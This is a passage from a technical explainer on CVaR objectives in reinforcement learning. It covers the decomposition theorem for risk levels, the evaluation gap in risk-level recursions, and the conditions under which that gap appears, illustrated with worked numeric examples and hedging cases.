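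The agents also reduced risk in different ways. At α = 0.05, the static agent made an average profit of 0.22 dollars, with a standard deviation of 2.64. The dynamic agents lost about 1.1 dollars on average, with standard deviations between 1.7 and 1.9. The static agent generally held more stock, which Zhang and Godin explain as an attempt to earn the stocks' expected return as a buffer against a shortfall at the end. Holding more stock makes the portfolio's value fluctuate more along the way, which nested CVaR penalises every day.

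Zhang and Godin then tested the same agents on options with less time to run, measuring the average of the worst 5% of losses each time. For agents trained at α = 0.05, the results were:

| Months to run | Static agent | Six dynamic agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.16 | 4.34 to 4.84 |
| 6 | 4.35 | 3.64 to 3.98 |
| 4 | 4.60 | 3.58 to 3.81 |
| 2 | 4.63 | 3.58 to 3.68 |

The dynamic agents did better at six months or less. The pattern was mostly the same at the other levels, although three of the six agents trained at α = 0.025 did worse than the static agent at six months. Zhang and Godin take this as an argument for time-consistent objectives. The result is good evidence that a policy committed to a one-year goal can be a poor choice for someone who takes over partway through, but it doesn't show that nested CVaR is the better objective for a short option, because the comparison included no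 static agent trained on short options.

Zhang and Godin also used one fixed random seed, so their results don't show how much the agents vary between training runs. Neither type of agent could see its accumulated profit or loss, which the best static policy may need, so a better static agent may exist. They also state that an optimal policy under nested CVaR stays optimal at later stages, but Shapiro and Ugurlu's example shows that this can fail when several policies tie. Training of the dynamic agents diverged unless each day had its own networks and the values were shifted to keep them small.

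Varying the CVaR level over time may also make a static plan look optimal later, without changing the objective. Zhang and Godin mention a 2016 result by Godin that the static objective is consistent with such a CVaR under technical conditions. They didn't use it because the levels are hard to derive. The technical conditions matter, since in the running example no level in s1 makes a3 the best action.

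## How does the risk level pass from one decision to the next?

No formula can compute today's static CVaR from tomorrow's CVaRs at the same level alone, but one exists if it can use other levels. In the four-scenario counterexample by Gérard and colleagues, plans A and B have the same CVaRs at level 0.5 tomorrow. But at level 1, where CVaR is the plain mean, the first pair of scenarios is worth −3 under plan A and −2 under plan B. That mean matters today because the worst half of plan A's outcomes is exactly the first pair, while the worst half of plan B's takes one scenario from each pair. A backward method therefore needs the right level for every state.

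Pflug and Pichler proved a theorem for finding that level in *Multistage Optimization* in 2011, and Chow and colleagues based their risk-level recursion on it. The theorem requires letting the risk level vary, and the abstract of *Time-inconsistent multistage stochastic programs* (2011) states the same condition for a wider class of problems.

### The decomposition theorem

Take a fixed policy, and let CVaR_y(s) be the CVaR at level y of the rewards still to come from state s. The theorem, written for rewards, is:

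CVaR_y(s) = the minimum over ξ of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′) × ξ(s′) × [ R(s′) + CVaR_y′(s′) ], where y′ = y × ξ(s′)

P(s′) is the probability of moving to s′, and R(s′) is the reward for that move. The factors ξ(s′) must lie between 0 and 1/y, and the new probabilities P(s′) × ξ(s′) must add up to 1. The adversary is the same as in the reweighting form of CVaR, but here it reweights only the next transition. When it raises or lowers a state's probability, that state's level rises or falls too.

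The level therefore reflects how much reweighting the adversary has already done. Starting from α = 0.5, the adversary can at most double the probability of a path. If it doubles the probability of the first transition, the level becomes 1, where the largest factor is 1, so it cannot increase the probability of any later transition. Under nested CVaR, the level resets to α at every step, so the adversary can double a transition's probability each time.

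A policy is fixed if its action after every history is chosen in advance. Its actions can depend on the whole history, in which case the formula uses histories instead of states, but they can't depend on the factors the adversary picks.

### Why the theorem is true

Hau and colleagues give a short proof that starts from the reweighting form for the whole return and splits the adversary's choice into two stages.

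1. Each complete outcome has a probability q. The adversary chooses new probabilities r that add up to 1, with each r at most q/α, to make the mean return as low as possible. By definition, that lowest mean is the CVaR.
2. Let w be the total new probability of all outcomes that pass through a given next state, and p its original probability. Adding up the limits on those outcomes shows that w is at most p/α. The adversary can therefore choose w for every state first, and then divide each w among the outcomes in that state.
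3. Once the w's are set, the states no longer affect each other, because each remaining limit concerns a single outcome. The adversary can minimise separately in each state.
4. Within one state, the original conditional probability of an outcome is q/p and the new one is r/w. The limit r ≤ q/α becomes r/w ≤ (q/p) × p/(αw). So the adversary can multiply each conditional probability by at most 1/(αw/p), which is exactly the limit for CVaR at level αw/p. The lowest mean in this state is the CVaR at that level.

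Setting ξ = w/p gives the formula, in which the new level is α × ξ. A state with w = 0 adds nothing to the sum. A reward the agent has already collected is a fixed amount, so it adds to the CVaR of the remaining return. The same argument works from any later point with the current level in place of α, and repeating it from the last step back to the start gives the static CVaR of the whole return.

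Step 3 relies on CVaR's definition and fails for some similar measures. Entropic value-at-risk, for instance, limits the total distortion of all probabilities together (their relative entropy is at most −log α), so even after the w's are set, more distortion in one state leaves less for the others. Hau and colleagues show that a published recursion for that measure, by Xinyi Ni and Lifeng Lai, is wrong even when there is only one action. In their example, which has two equally likely states that pay 1 and 0, with α = 0.75, the recursion gives 1/3, but the true value is about 0.14.

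### What the level measures

The theorem also means that a state's new level is the share of its outcomes that are in the tail. The static adversary's factor is 1/α for outcomes in the tail, 0 for those outside it and something in between for those on the edge. Pflug and Pichler proved that the best factor for a state is the average of these whole-return factors over all the outcomes that pass through it, which is 1/α times the share of those outcomes that are in the tail. Multiplying by α to get the new level leaves the share.

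For a fixed policy, the risk level at any point is the share of the futures from that point that are among the worst α of all futures from the start. If an outcome straddles the edge of this worst α, only the part inside counts.

So the levels of the next states, weighted by their probabilities, average to the current level. The sum of P(s′) × y × ξ(s′) is y because the new probabilities, P(s′) × ξ(s′), sum to 1. If half of all futures are in the tail now, then on average half must still be in the tail after the next transition, so if the level falls below one half in one state, it must rise above one half in another.

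A risk level of 0 or 1 never changes. If none of the futures from a state are in the tail, none of the futures from later states can be, and if all of them are, all the later ones must be too. At level 1, the policy's remaining rewards count at their mean. This is why the committed agent in Gagne and Dayan's problem used a level of 1.0 in state B.

### The running example

At α = 0.5, the returns of each policy determine the levels for s1 and s2. Under a1, the tail consists of the −600, with probability 1/8, and enough of the 200 to make up the remaining 3/8. State s1 has probability 1/2, so its level, the share of its futures in the tail, is 1/8 ÷ 1/2 = 0.25. Under a2, every future from s1 is in the tail, so its level is 1. Under a3, the −100 is in the tail and the 400 is not, so the level of s1 is 0.5.

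| Policy | Level in s1 | CVaR in s1 at that level | Level in s2 | Value in s2 | New probabilities of s1 and s2 | Recursion value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.25 | −600 | 0.75 | 200 | 1/4 and 3/4 | 0 |
| a2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| a3 | 0.5 | −100 | 0.5 | 200 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 50 |

The recursion values are the true static CVaRs of 0, 0 and 50. In every row the two levels average to 0.5.

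An algorithm doesn't need to know the tail in advance, because the minimisation finds the levels. With two equally likely states and α = 0.5, the levels of s1 and s2 must add up to 1. If x is the level in s1, the expression to minimise is x × CVaR_x(s1) + (1 − x) × 200. This table shows its value for several choices of x.

| Level x in s1 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
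| 0.25 | **0** | 150 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | **50** |
| 0.75 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 300 | **0** | 150 |

The lowest value in each column is the static CVaR. Any other level gives a number too high. For example, keeping the level at 0.5 in both states gives the static CVaR for a3 but 100 for a1 and a2.

Pflug and Pichler prove in general that leaving the level unchanged and averaging tomorrow's CVaRs never gives less than the static CVaR. They illustrate the difference with an example by Philippe Artzner and co-authors, a bet with six equally likely payoffs and α = 2/3. Tomorrow the agent learns whether the payoff will be one of 14, 12 and −10, or one of 22, 22 and −20. The CVaR at level 2/3 is then 1 in both cases, so the bet looks acceptable whatever the agent learns. Today, however, its CVaR is −1. The worst four payoffs are −20, −10, 12 and 14, which include all of the first group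 and a third of the second, so the levels that reproduce the static CVaR are 1 and 1/3. At these levels the first group is worth its mean of 5⅓ and the second is worth −20. Weighting them by the new probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 gives 4 − 5 = −1.

### Levels over several steps

With more steps, the risk level looks more like a forecast. Suppose an agent wins or loses 1 on each of three fair coin flips, with α = 0.5. The four sequences with at least two losses make up the worst half of the eight possible sequences, so the level at any point is the probability of ending with at least two losses.

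| Flips so far | Level | CVaR of the remaining flips at that level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| One loss | 0.75 | −0.67 |
| One win | 0.25 | −2 |
| Two losses | 1 | 0 |
| One of each | 0.5 | −1 |
| Two wins | 0 | no effect on the value |

The first row follows from the next two when the adversary raises the probability of a loss from 1/2 to 3/4. Its value is then 3/4 × (−1 − 0.67) + 1/4 × (1 − 2) = −1.5, which is the static CVaR of the total.

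The risk level rises after a loss, and a higher level means less caution. After one loss, three quarters of the possible futures are in the tail, so CVaR averages over most of what can still happen, including some of the better outcomes. After a win, only the worst quarter is in the tail.

The factors along any path multiply to the factor for the whole return. For three losses in a row, they are 3/2, 4/3 and 1. Their product is 2, the largest factor the static adversary may use at α = 0.5.

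The level also summarizes the agent's past. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, Gupta and Shao, 2024) describes it as an "information state", a summary that is enough to evaluate what comes next. Other methods use the total collected so far for this purpose.

### The level belongs to one policy

At α = 0.5, the risk level of s1 is 0.25, 1 or 0.5, depending on what the agent will do there. The agent therefore can't look up its level before it has decided what to do in s1.

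A state's risk level also depends on the rest of the problem. Under a3, the level in s1 is 0.5 as long as the return from s2 is between −100 and 400. If only the return from s2 changed, to 500, all the futures from s1 would be in the tail and the level in s1 would be 1. With a return of −1,000 from s2, the level would be 0. If the return from s2 were exactly 400, there would be a tie, and any level from 0.5 to 1 would be correct and give the same CVaR.

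The level in s1 also does not always change with the starting level. Under a3, it is 0.5 for every starting level from 0.25 to 0.75. Over that range, a larger tail only includes more of the 200 from s2, so the share of s1's futures in the tail stays the same.

Pflug and Pichler (2015), in *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals*, extend the theorem to other coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the return. They stress that the updated measures cannot be fixed in advance, because they depend on the problem and apply after the fact. They also argue that new information must change a decision maker's preferences over the remaining options, because otherwise those preferences would conflict with the original goal. On this view, an agent that keeps using α = 0.5 in s1 has changed its goal.

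The level that correctly evaluates a policy may not be one at which the policy's actions are optimal. The level for a3 in s1 is 0.5, and a3 is the worst of the three actions at that level, so an agent that computed the level and then picked the best action at it would not choose a3. The theorem doesn't cover such an agent, because it applies only to policies whose actions are fixed before the adversary chooses its factors. For policies that choose actions by the level, the recursion can give too high a value.

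### Why a bounded level attracted users

For a fixed policy in a small problem, listing the returns and averaging the worst ones is an easier way to get the CVaR than the recursion. But the number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of steps, and the recursion replaces them with a table of states and risk levels.

The main alternative to a table of states and risk levels is a table of states and running totals. The range of the totals depends on the size of the rewards and the number of steps, and may have no natural limit. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid of levels can serve for any problem, as Godbout and Durand point out.

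To get values at levels between the grid points, Chow and colleagues interpolate y × CVaR_y instead of CVaR_y. This product is the contribution of the worst fraction y of outcomes to the mean, and when the outcomes are discrete, its graph against y consists of straight segments. For a1 in s1, it falls by 600 per unit of y up to y = 0.25 and then rises by 600 per unit. With rewards, the product is also convex in y, so a linear programming solver can handle each minimisation.

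Straight lines between grid points lie on or above a convex curve, so the interpolated values are either exact or too high. With a grid point at every 0.2, the recursion gives 40 for a1 and 70 for a3 instead of 0 and 50. With a point at every 0.05, it is exact for all three policies, because the grid then includes 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Chow and colleagues work with costs, and by their bound the interpolated value is at or below the true CVaR. It can therefore make a policy look safer than it is, although they call it a conservative estimate.

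This error shrinks to zero as the grid gets finer, unlike the evaluation gap. Chow and colleagues bound it for grids in which each level is a constant multiple of the one before, which puts more points near 0. In a path-planning test on a 3,312-cell map, they used 21 levels per cell, or about 70,000 combinations of cell and level, and the computation took about two hours.

Another advantage is that one backward pass evaluates a policy for all starting levels, because the table holds the CVaR at every level on the grid. Chow and colleagues expected that one pass of optimisation would also find the best policy for every starting level.

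## Why can a policy's computed value differ from its true CVaR?

To find good policies as well as evaluate them, Chow and colleagues let the action depend on the risk level. The decomposition theorem covers only actions fixed in advance, so it does not apply to the resulting recursion.

### Policies that depend on the risk level

A risk-dependent policy chooses its action from the current state and the current risk level. One such policy for the running example takes a1 in s1 when the level is above 0.5, and a2 otherwise. This is the policy that the method of Chow and colleagues finds, because at every level it picks the action with the highest CVaR at that level. (At exactly 0.5, a1 and a2 tie.)

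Godbout and Durand define the value of a risk-dependent policy by putting its actions into the theorem's formula. Without discounting, it reads:

V(s, y) = the minimum over ξ of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′) × ξ(s′) × [ R(s′) + V(s′, y′) ], where y′ = y × ξ(s′)

P and R are those of the action that the policy takes in state s at level y, and V is 0 after the last step. The recursion value is V(start, α). The formula looks the same as the theorem's, but here the factors also affect what the agent does next, because a different ξ(s′) gives a different level in s′, where the policy may take a different action.

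To run the policy, the agent starts at level α and multiplies the level by the minimising factor after each transition. The history of states and actions therefore determines both the level and the next action. The result is an ordinary history-based policy, called the induced policy. The same risk-dependent policy can induce different behaviour for different starting values of α.

The evaluation gap compares the two numbers:

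evaluation gap = V(start, α) − CVaR_α(return of the induced policy)

### A gap of 100

Let α = 0.5, and let w be the probability of s1 after the adversary reweights the states. Each state originally has probability 1/2, so the level in s1 is 0.5 × w ÷ 0.5 = w. State s2 has the remaining probability, 1 − w, and a return of 200.

If w is at most 0.5, the policy takes a2. State s1 is then worth 0, and the total is 200 − 200w.

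If w is above 0.5, the policy takes a1. The worst fraction w of a1's outcomes consists of −600 with probability 1/4 and 600 with probability w − 1/4, so s1 adds 600w − 300. Adding 200 × (1 − w) for s2 gives a total of 400w − 100.

| w, also the level in s1 | Action in s1 | Total for this policy | Total for "always a2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a2 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.25 | a2 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.5 | a2 | **100** | 100 |
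| 0.75 | a1 | 200 | 50 |
| 1 | a1 | 300 | **0** |

The total falls until w = 0.5 and then rises, so its minimum, the recursion value, is 100. The minimising factors are 1 for both states, so the level stays at 0.5 and the agent takes a2 if it reaches s1. Its return is 0 or 200 with equal probability. The worst half of the runs return 0, so the static CVaR is 0 and the gap is 100. If the policy took a1 at exactly 0.5 instead, the recursion value would still be 100 and the static CVaR still 0.

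The recursion's value for a2 equals the mean return of a2, 100, because factors of 1 leave the probabilities unchanged. The recursion has averaged over all runs instead of only the worst half.

The same policy also has a gap at other starting levels, about 33 at α = 0.3 and about 71 at α = 0.7. There is no gap when α is at most 0.25 or above 0.75.

### Why the minimum misses the true tail

Under a2, the worst half of the runs lies entirely in s1. To average over those runs, the adversary has to double the probability of s1, which means w = 1 and a level of 1 in s1. But at level 1 the policy switches to a1, which has a mean of 300 in s1. To get a total of 0, the adversary would need to combine w = 1 with a2, which the recursion doesn't allow.

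When run from α = 0.5, the agent never takes a1. The recursion value is 100 only because the policy would take a1 at higher levels. The policy "always a2" produces the same behaviour and returns, but its recursion value is 0. Policies that behave identically when run can therefore have different recursion values.

The level also no longer equals the share of a state's futures that are in the tail, as it does for a fixed policy. The agent carries a level of 0.5 into both states, but the true shares are 1 in s1 and 0 in s2.

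The recursion value is never lower than the static CVaR, so a policy can look safer than it is but not riskier. Multiplying the minimising factors along each path gives a valid reweighting of the induced policy's return, and the mean under this reweighting is the recursion value. The static adversary could use the same reweighting, but it may have another that gives a lower mean.

Hau and colleagues explain the failure by the order in which the agent and an adversary move. In static CVaR, the agent chooses a policy first, and the adversary then picks the worst reweighting for it. The best the agent can do is 50, with a3. When the recursion optimises, it reverses this order, so the adversary picks w and the agent then picks the best action for the resulting level. The agent can choose a2 against a low w and a1 against a high one, so it always gets at least 100.

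Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the reversed order gives a value at least as high. Chow and colleagues assumed the two values are equal, a condition known as a saddle point, and other papers assumed it implicitly. Hau and colleagues suspect the mistake went unnoticed because the recursion works for evaluating fixed policies.

Value-at-risk (VaR) doesn't have this problem. Its decomposition maximises over risk levels, and the order of this maximisation and the one over policies doesn't matter. Hau and colleagues proved that a risk-level recursion therefore finds the best policy for VaR, if VaR is defined as the upper quantile.

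In another of their examples, the gap depends on how the agent breaks a tie. States s1 and s2 are again equally likely, α is 0.5, and s2 pays 10. In s1, a1 pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, while a2 pays 0. The recursion gives an overall value of 4 and assigns s1 a level of 0.6. Both actions have a CVaR of 0 at that level, so the recursion doesn't favor either. If the agent takes a2, its static CVaR is 0 and the gap is 4. If it takes a1, its static CVaR is −14 and the gap is 18.

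### A finer grid does not help

The gap of 100 arises even though the calculation above allows every level between 0 and 1, so discretization does not cause it. Interpolating between grid points spaced 0.2 apart would raise the recursion value to 120, and refining the grid would remove only the extra 20. Hau and colleagues conclude that the method is suboptimal however fine the grid is, which contradicts Chow and colleagues' published optimality results.

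### The same level can require different actions

At level 0.5 in s1, a2 has a CVaR of 0 and a3 has a CVaR of −100, yet taking a3 is the best plan from the start. Comparing both actions at level 0.5 is misleading because that level is correct for a3, but the correct level for a2 is 1.

Action a2 still ranks first in s1 when each action is evaluated at its correct level. But that ranking leaves out s2, which adds 100 to the total under a3 and nothing under a2, so the actions can only be compared by their totals at the start.

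The method of Chow and colleagues selects an action in s1 separately at each level, so it cannot record that a2 and a3 need different levels. It compares actions at the same level and therefore never chooses a3.

This also rules out a single policy for all starting levels. Godbout and Durand look at three of them:

| Starting level α | Best plan | Its level in s1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | a2 | 0.5 |
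| 0.5 | a3 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | a1 | 0.5 |

The agent reaches s1 at level 0.5 in all three cases, but the optimal action is different in each. A policy that depends only on the state and the level must behave the same way in all three, so no risk-dependent policy is optimal for every starting level.

### Can a varying risk level make a static plan consistent?

This seems to conflict with a result that Zhang and Godin attribute to Godin's *Minimizing CVaR in global dynamic hedging with transaction costs* (2016), that a CVaR whose level varies over time can make the static objective consistent. If this result held in general, every later state would have a level at which the rest of the best static plan is still optimal.

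The running example is a counterexample, because no level in s1 makes a3 the best action, not even the one that evaluates it correctly.

The claim holds in some hedging problems. Marzban, Delage and Li (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging*, describe a trader who has sold an option to buy a stock at 100 and hedges it by holding shares. The stock starts at 100 and moves twice, with nine equally likely outcomes. The trader minimises the average of the worst 40% of losses, so α is 0.4.

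The best plan is to buy 0.93 shares at the start and adjust the holding after the first move. The table compares this plan with what the trader would do if they re-evaluated at α = 0.4. The last two columns come from solving the example for the levels.

| Price after the first move | Shares in the static plan | Shares if re-evaluated at 0.4 | Levels at which the plan is optimal | Level under the decomposition theorem |
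|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 to 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.47 to 0.80 | 0.47 |

In every row, the static plan is optimal at the level given by the theorem, and the three levels average to 0.4, as they should. For a price of 80, Marzban and colleagues report only a narrow band of levels near 0.80, but the same holding is optimal at levels down to 0.47. A trader who instead re-evaluated at level 0.4 would have a CVaR of 27.94 at the start, compared with 26.36 for the static plan.

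The trader can hold any number of shares, while the agent in s1 of the running example has to pick one action. The gap disappears if we remove a3 and let the agent take any fraction of a1. Taking one third of a1 pays −200 with probability 1/4 and 200 with probability 3/4. The worst half of all runs then consists of −200 with probability 1/8 and 200 with probability 3/8, so the static CVaR is 100, which equals the recursion value. The agent has to take a share of the payoff, because choosing a1 at random one third of the time would not raise the CVaR.

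More generally, the order of moves doesn't matter when the trader can choose any holding within fixed limits and the loss is convex in the holdings. Proportional transaction costs keep the loss convex. Under these conditions, there is one reweighting for which the static plan is optimal. In each later state, that reweighting gives a level at which the rest of the plan is also optimal. This may be why the varying-level claim comes from the hedging literature. The claim fails when the choices are separate alternatives, as they are in most reinforcement learning problems with a finite set of actions.

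Jalili and Gaillardetz (2026), in *A Global Time-Consistent CVaR Hedging Strategy*, are more cautious about Godin's method, which fixes a loss threshold, finds the best trades for that threshold by working backwards, and then picks the best threshold. They say there is no general guarantee that the strategy stays optimal, and that this depends on the model, including the asset prices, the option and the permitted trades. Their alternative works backwards over risk levels and optimises the later trades separately at each level, so it needs a saddle point too.

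The varying risk level is also useful when selling a large block of shares. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Execution via a Conditional Value-at-Risk Objective* (2022) treats the problem as a continuous-time game between a trader and an adversary who controls the risk level. When the level rises, the trader becomes closer to risk-neutral and sells more slowly.

Even when suitable levels exist, they may not determine the plan. In the hedging example, if the stock is at 100 after the first move, every holding from 0.62 to 1 share has the same CVaR at the exact level, about 0.54. A trader who knew only the level could therefore choose 1 share instead of the planned 0.77. With the other holdings unchanged, this would raise the CVaR at the start from 26.36 to about 29.60, so the trader also has to remember the planned holding.

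## Under exactly what conditions does the gap appear?

The a1/a2 policy from the last section plays a1 in s1 at levels above 0.5 and a2 at levels up to 0.5. From a starting level of 0.5, it behaves exactly like "always a2", which has no gap, yet its recursion value is 100 too high. Godbout and Durand found a condition that separates the two cases for deterministic policies in processes with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps.

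The static CVaR is the lowest mean return that a static adversary can reach by picking one factor for each complete history of states and actions. The recursion value is the lowest value that a one-step adversary can reach by picking factors for single transitions. The gap is zero if the one-step adversary can reach a value as low as the static CVaR.

### The recursion as a single minimisation

The recursion contains a small minimisation for each state and level, and each uses the results of the later ones. Godbout and Durand replace them with a single minimisation over tables. A table fixes all the one-step adversary's factors in advance, with an entry for every state, level and action. Each table gives the policy a value, computed from the recursion's formula with the table's factors in place of the minimum. The recursion value is the lowest of these values.

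One table can be the worst for every state and level at once. Lowering the value of a later state never raises the value of an earlier one, so the adversary never has to do less damage at one state and level to do more at another.

This assumes that a lowest value exists, which can fail when the policy's action changes abruptly with the level. Suppose a policy plays a2 in s1 below level 0.75 and a3 from 0.75 up. At α = 0.5, the total falls towards 50 as the level in s1 rises towards 0.75, then jumps to 100 at 0.75. No table reaches 50, so there are no minimising factors for the agent to follow. The problem disappears if the adversary can choose from only finitely many levels, as in some implementations.

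### Why the recursion value is never too low

Multiplying the one-step factors along a history gives a factor for the whole history. If the one-step factors are the minimising ones, these products have three properties.

1. No product is larger than 1/α. Each factor multiplies the current level, so the level after the last step is α times the product. A factor can be at most 1 divided by the current level, which keeps the level at or below 1.
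2. The products average to 1 over all histories. The factors for the last transition average to 1, so adding up over the last transition leaves the same sum for histories that are one step shorter. Repeating this removes every step.
3. The mean return under the products is the recursion value. The recursion weights each reward by the factors up to that transition, and the later factors average to 1, so they don't change its weight.

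The first two properties make the products a valid reweighting of the induced policy's histories, so the static CVaR is at most the recursion value and the gap is never negative.

Every reweighting of histories can be split into one-step factors, where the factor for a transition is the ratio of its new conditional probability to its old one. Chow and colleagues rely on this when they interpret CVaR as the worst case over distorted transition probabilities. A positive gap can still arise because the factors also set the levels, and the levels set the actions. A split may lead to a level at which the policy would act differently, and then the history being reweighted doesn't occur.

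### A slip in Proposition 1

Godbout and Durand state the link between products and values more broadly than this, and their statement is false as worded. They claim in Proposition 1 that, for any table of one-step factors, the value under that table equals the mean return of the induced policy, reweighted by the products.

For the a1/a2 policy at α = 0.5, a table that gives s1 a factor of 2 and s2 a factor of 0 raises the level in s1 to 1, so the policy plays a1 there. If the table leaves a1's outcomes unchanged, the resulting value is the mean of a1, 300. But the induced policy plays a2, because its levels come from the minimising factors and stay at 0.5. Reweighting its two histories by 2 and 0 gives a mean of 0.

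The proof assumes that the actions in the induced policy's histories are the ones the policy takes at the table's levels. This is true of the minimising table because it defines the induced policy. The upper bound needs only that table, so it still holds. For any other table, the equality describes how the agent would act if it updated its level with that table's factors. Here, it would play a1, and the reweighted mean would be 300, as expected.

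A related definition needs the same correction. Godbout and Durand call a history reweighting "realizable" if it is the product of some table's factors. Read literally, this includes the factors of 2 and 0 for a2, even though the policy would never play a2 at the resulting level. The definition should also require that, at the table's levels, the policy takes the actions in the histories. Their main theorem still holds because one of its constraints already requires this.

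### Three constraints on the levels

Take a risk-dependent policy, a starting level α and a reweighting of the induced policy's histories. Now assign a level to every point that a history passes through. Godbout and Durand require three things of the assignment:

- **Endpoints:** the level is α at the start, and after each complete history it is α times that history's factor.
- **Averaging:** the level at each step is the average of the possible next levels, weighted by their original probabilities.
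- **Actions:** at each step, the policy's action for the current state and the assigned level is the action that the history contains.

Their averaging constraint divides each next level by the current one and requires the ratios to average to 1. The constraint here is the same, except that it also works when the current level is 0.

By the theorem, the gap is zero exactly when at least one reweighting that attains the static CVaR has an assignment that meets all three constraints.

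Suppose first that the gap is zero. Reweighting the return by the products of the minimising factors gives a mean equal to the recursion value. Since this is also the static CVaR, the products are an optimal reweighting. The levels that the agent carries at each point start at α and end at α times the product, so they meet the endpoint constraint. They meet the averaging constraint because the factors average to 1 at every step, and the action constraint because the agent chooses its actions by these levels.

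For the other direction, suppose an optimal reweighting has an assignment that meets the constraints. Let the factor for each transition be the next level divided by the current one. Points at level 0 have no weight in the mean, so they can be left out.

1. The factors are allowed. They average to 1 by the averaging constraint, and none is larger than 1 divided by the current level, because no level is above 1.
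2. By the action constraint, the recursion evaluates the same action at each assigned level as the one in the history.
3. The recursion minimises over all allowed factors, so its value at each point is at most the value that these factors give. Working back from the last step, the recursion value at the start is at most the mean return under the products.
4. The product along a history is its final level divided by α, which is the history's factor by the endpoint constraint. So the mean in step 3 is the static CVaR.

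The recursion value is therefore at most the static CVaR. It is also never below it, so the two are equal.

The published proof uses a single table of factors indexed by state, level and action. This can fail when two histories reach the same state at the same level but the assignment then divides the level differently for each. The argument above avoids this problem by letting the factors differ between histories, which can't make the mean lower than the recursion's minimum.

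### Only the action constraint can fail

Once the reweighting is fixed, the endpoint and averaging constraints determine every level, because the final levels are known and averaging backwards gives the others. As Pflug and Pichler found for fixed policies, the level at each point is the share of that point's futures that are in the tail. At the start this share is α, as the endpoint constraint requires.

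An assignment that meets these two constraints therefore always exists, so the test depends only on the actions. Running the test means finding the tail share at every point the agent reaches and checking which action the policy would take at that level. If that is always the action the agent took, there is no gap.

Ties can produce several optimal reweightings, and only one of them needs to pass the test. Suppose s2 gives 400 instead of 200, and the policy plays a3 in s1 below level 0.6 and a1 from 0.6 up. At α = 0.5 the agent plays a3. The worst half of its returns contains the −100 and some of the 400s, which can come from either state, so the tail share in s1 can be anything from 0.5 to 1. A share of 0.5 passes the test, even though a share of 1 fails, so the recursion value and the static CVaR are both 150.

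### The a1/a2 policy fails

Starting from level α = 0.5, the a1/a2 policy produces two histories, ending in 0 and 200 with equal probability. The only optimal reweighting has factors of 2 and 0, so the final levels are 1 and 0. Action a2 has a single outcome, so the level in s1 must also be 1. But the policy plays a2 in s1 only at levels up to 0.5. No assignment of levels meets both requirements, so there is a gap.

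The same test accounts for the policy's gaps at other starting levels:

| Starting level | Level the agent carries into s1 | Action taken | Tail share in s1 | Policy's action at that share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | a2 | 0.4 | a2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | a2 | 0.6 | a1 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | a2 | 1 | a1 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | a2 | 1 | a1 | 71 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | a1 | 0.6 | a1 | 0 |

When the agent plays a2, the tail share in s1 is twice the starting level α, up to a maximum of 1. The gap opens when α passes 0.25, because the tail share then passes 0.5. Above α = 0.75, the agent plays a1 and the tail share is 2α − 1. This is more than 0.5, so the policy's action matches again and the gap closes.

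### A policy that passes

Godbout and Durand also give a risk-dependent policy without a gap. It plays a3 in s1 at levels of 0.5 and above, and a2 below 0.5. At α = 0.5, the recursion compares these totals:

| Level in s1 | Action in s1 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a2 | 200 |
| 0.25 | a2 | 150 |
| just under 0.5 | a2 | just over 100 |
| 0.5 | a3 | **50** |
| 0.75 | a3 | 100 |
| 1 | a3 | 150 |

The minimum is 50, at level 0.5, so the agent plays a3 if it reaches s1. The static adversary's factors for the returns of −100, 400 and 200 are 2, 0 and 1, which give final levels of 1, 0 and 0.5. The level in s1 is 0.5, the average of 1 and 0, and the level in s2 is also 0.5. The policy plays a3 at level 0.5, so all three constraints hold. The static CVaR and the recursion value are both 50.

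Since a3 is the worst action in s1 at level 0.5, a policy sometimes has to take an action that looks bad at the current level to be both optimal and free of a gap.

This policy has no gap at any starting level α, because the level the agent carries into s1 always equals the true tail share. When α is below 0.25, the agent reaches s1 at level 2α and plays a2. When α is between 0.25 and 0.75, it arrives at level 0.5 and plays a3. When α is higher, it arrives at level 2α − 1 and plays a3.

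A policy with no gap can still be suboptimal. Starting from α = 0.3, this policy plays a3, and the recursion correctly computes its static CVaR as −50, but a2 would give 0.

### Why Markov policies never have a gap

A Markov policy takes the same action in a state at every level, so it satisfies the action constraint. The tail shares always satisfy the other two constraints, so the gap is zero for every Markov policy. Godbout and Durand present this as an independent proof of what Hau and colleagues had already shown for fixed policies.

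### What the theorem leaves open

Godbout and Durand don't know how common gaps are. They show two policies in the same small process, one with a gap for half of all starting levels and one with no gap at any level. They ask whether the pattern depends on the process or holds more generally, but two examples can't answer this.

They also ask whether every history-based policy has a risk-dependent version without a gap. It does not, and a small example shows why. An agent first receives 6 or 0 with equal chance, and either way it then reaches the same state, which doesn't record the reward. There, action a pays 2 or −2 with equal chance, and action b pays 8 or −3. At α = 0.5, the four possible plans are:

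| Action after 6 | Action after 0 | Possible returns (probability 1/4 each) | Static CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 8, 4, 2, −2 | 0 |
| a | b | 8, 4, 8, −3 | **0.5** |
| b | a | 14, 3, 2, −2 | 0 |
| b | b | 14, 3, 8, −3 | 0 |

The best plan plays a after the 6 and b after the 0. Its worst half is the 4 and the −3, one from each branch, so the tail share in the shared state is 0.5 after either reward. To match this plan without a gap, a risk-dependent policy would have to play both a and b in the same state at the same level, which is impossible. So even for a single starting level, the best plan may have no gap-free version. Adding the reward collected so far to the state would remove the conflict, and running-total methods track this quantity.

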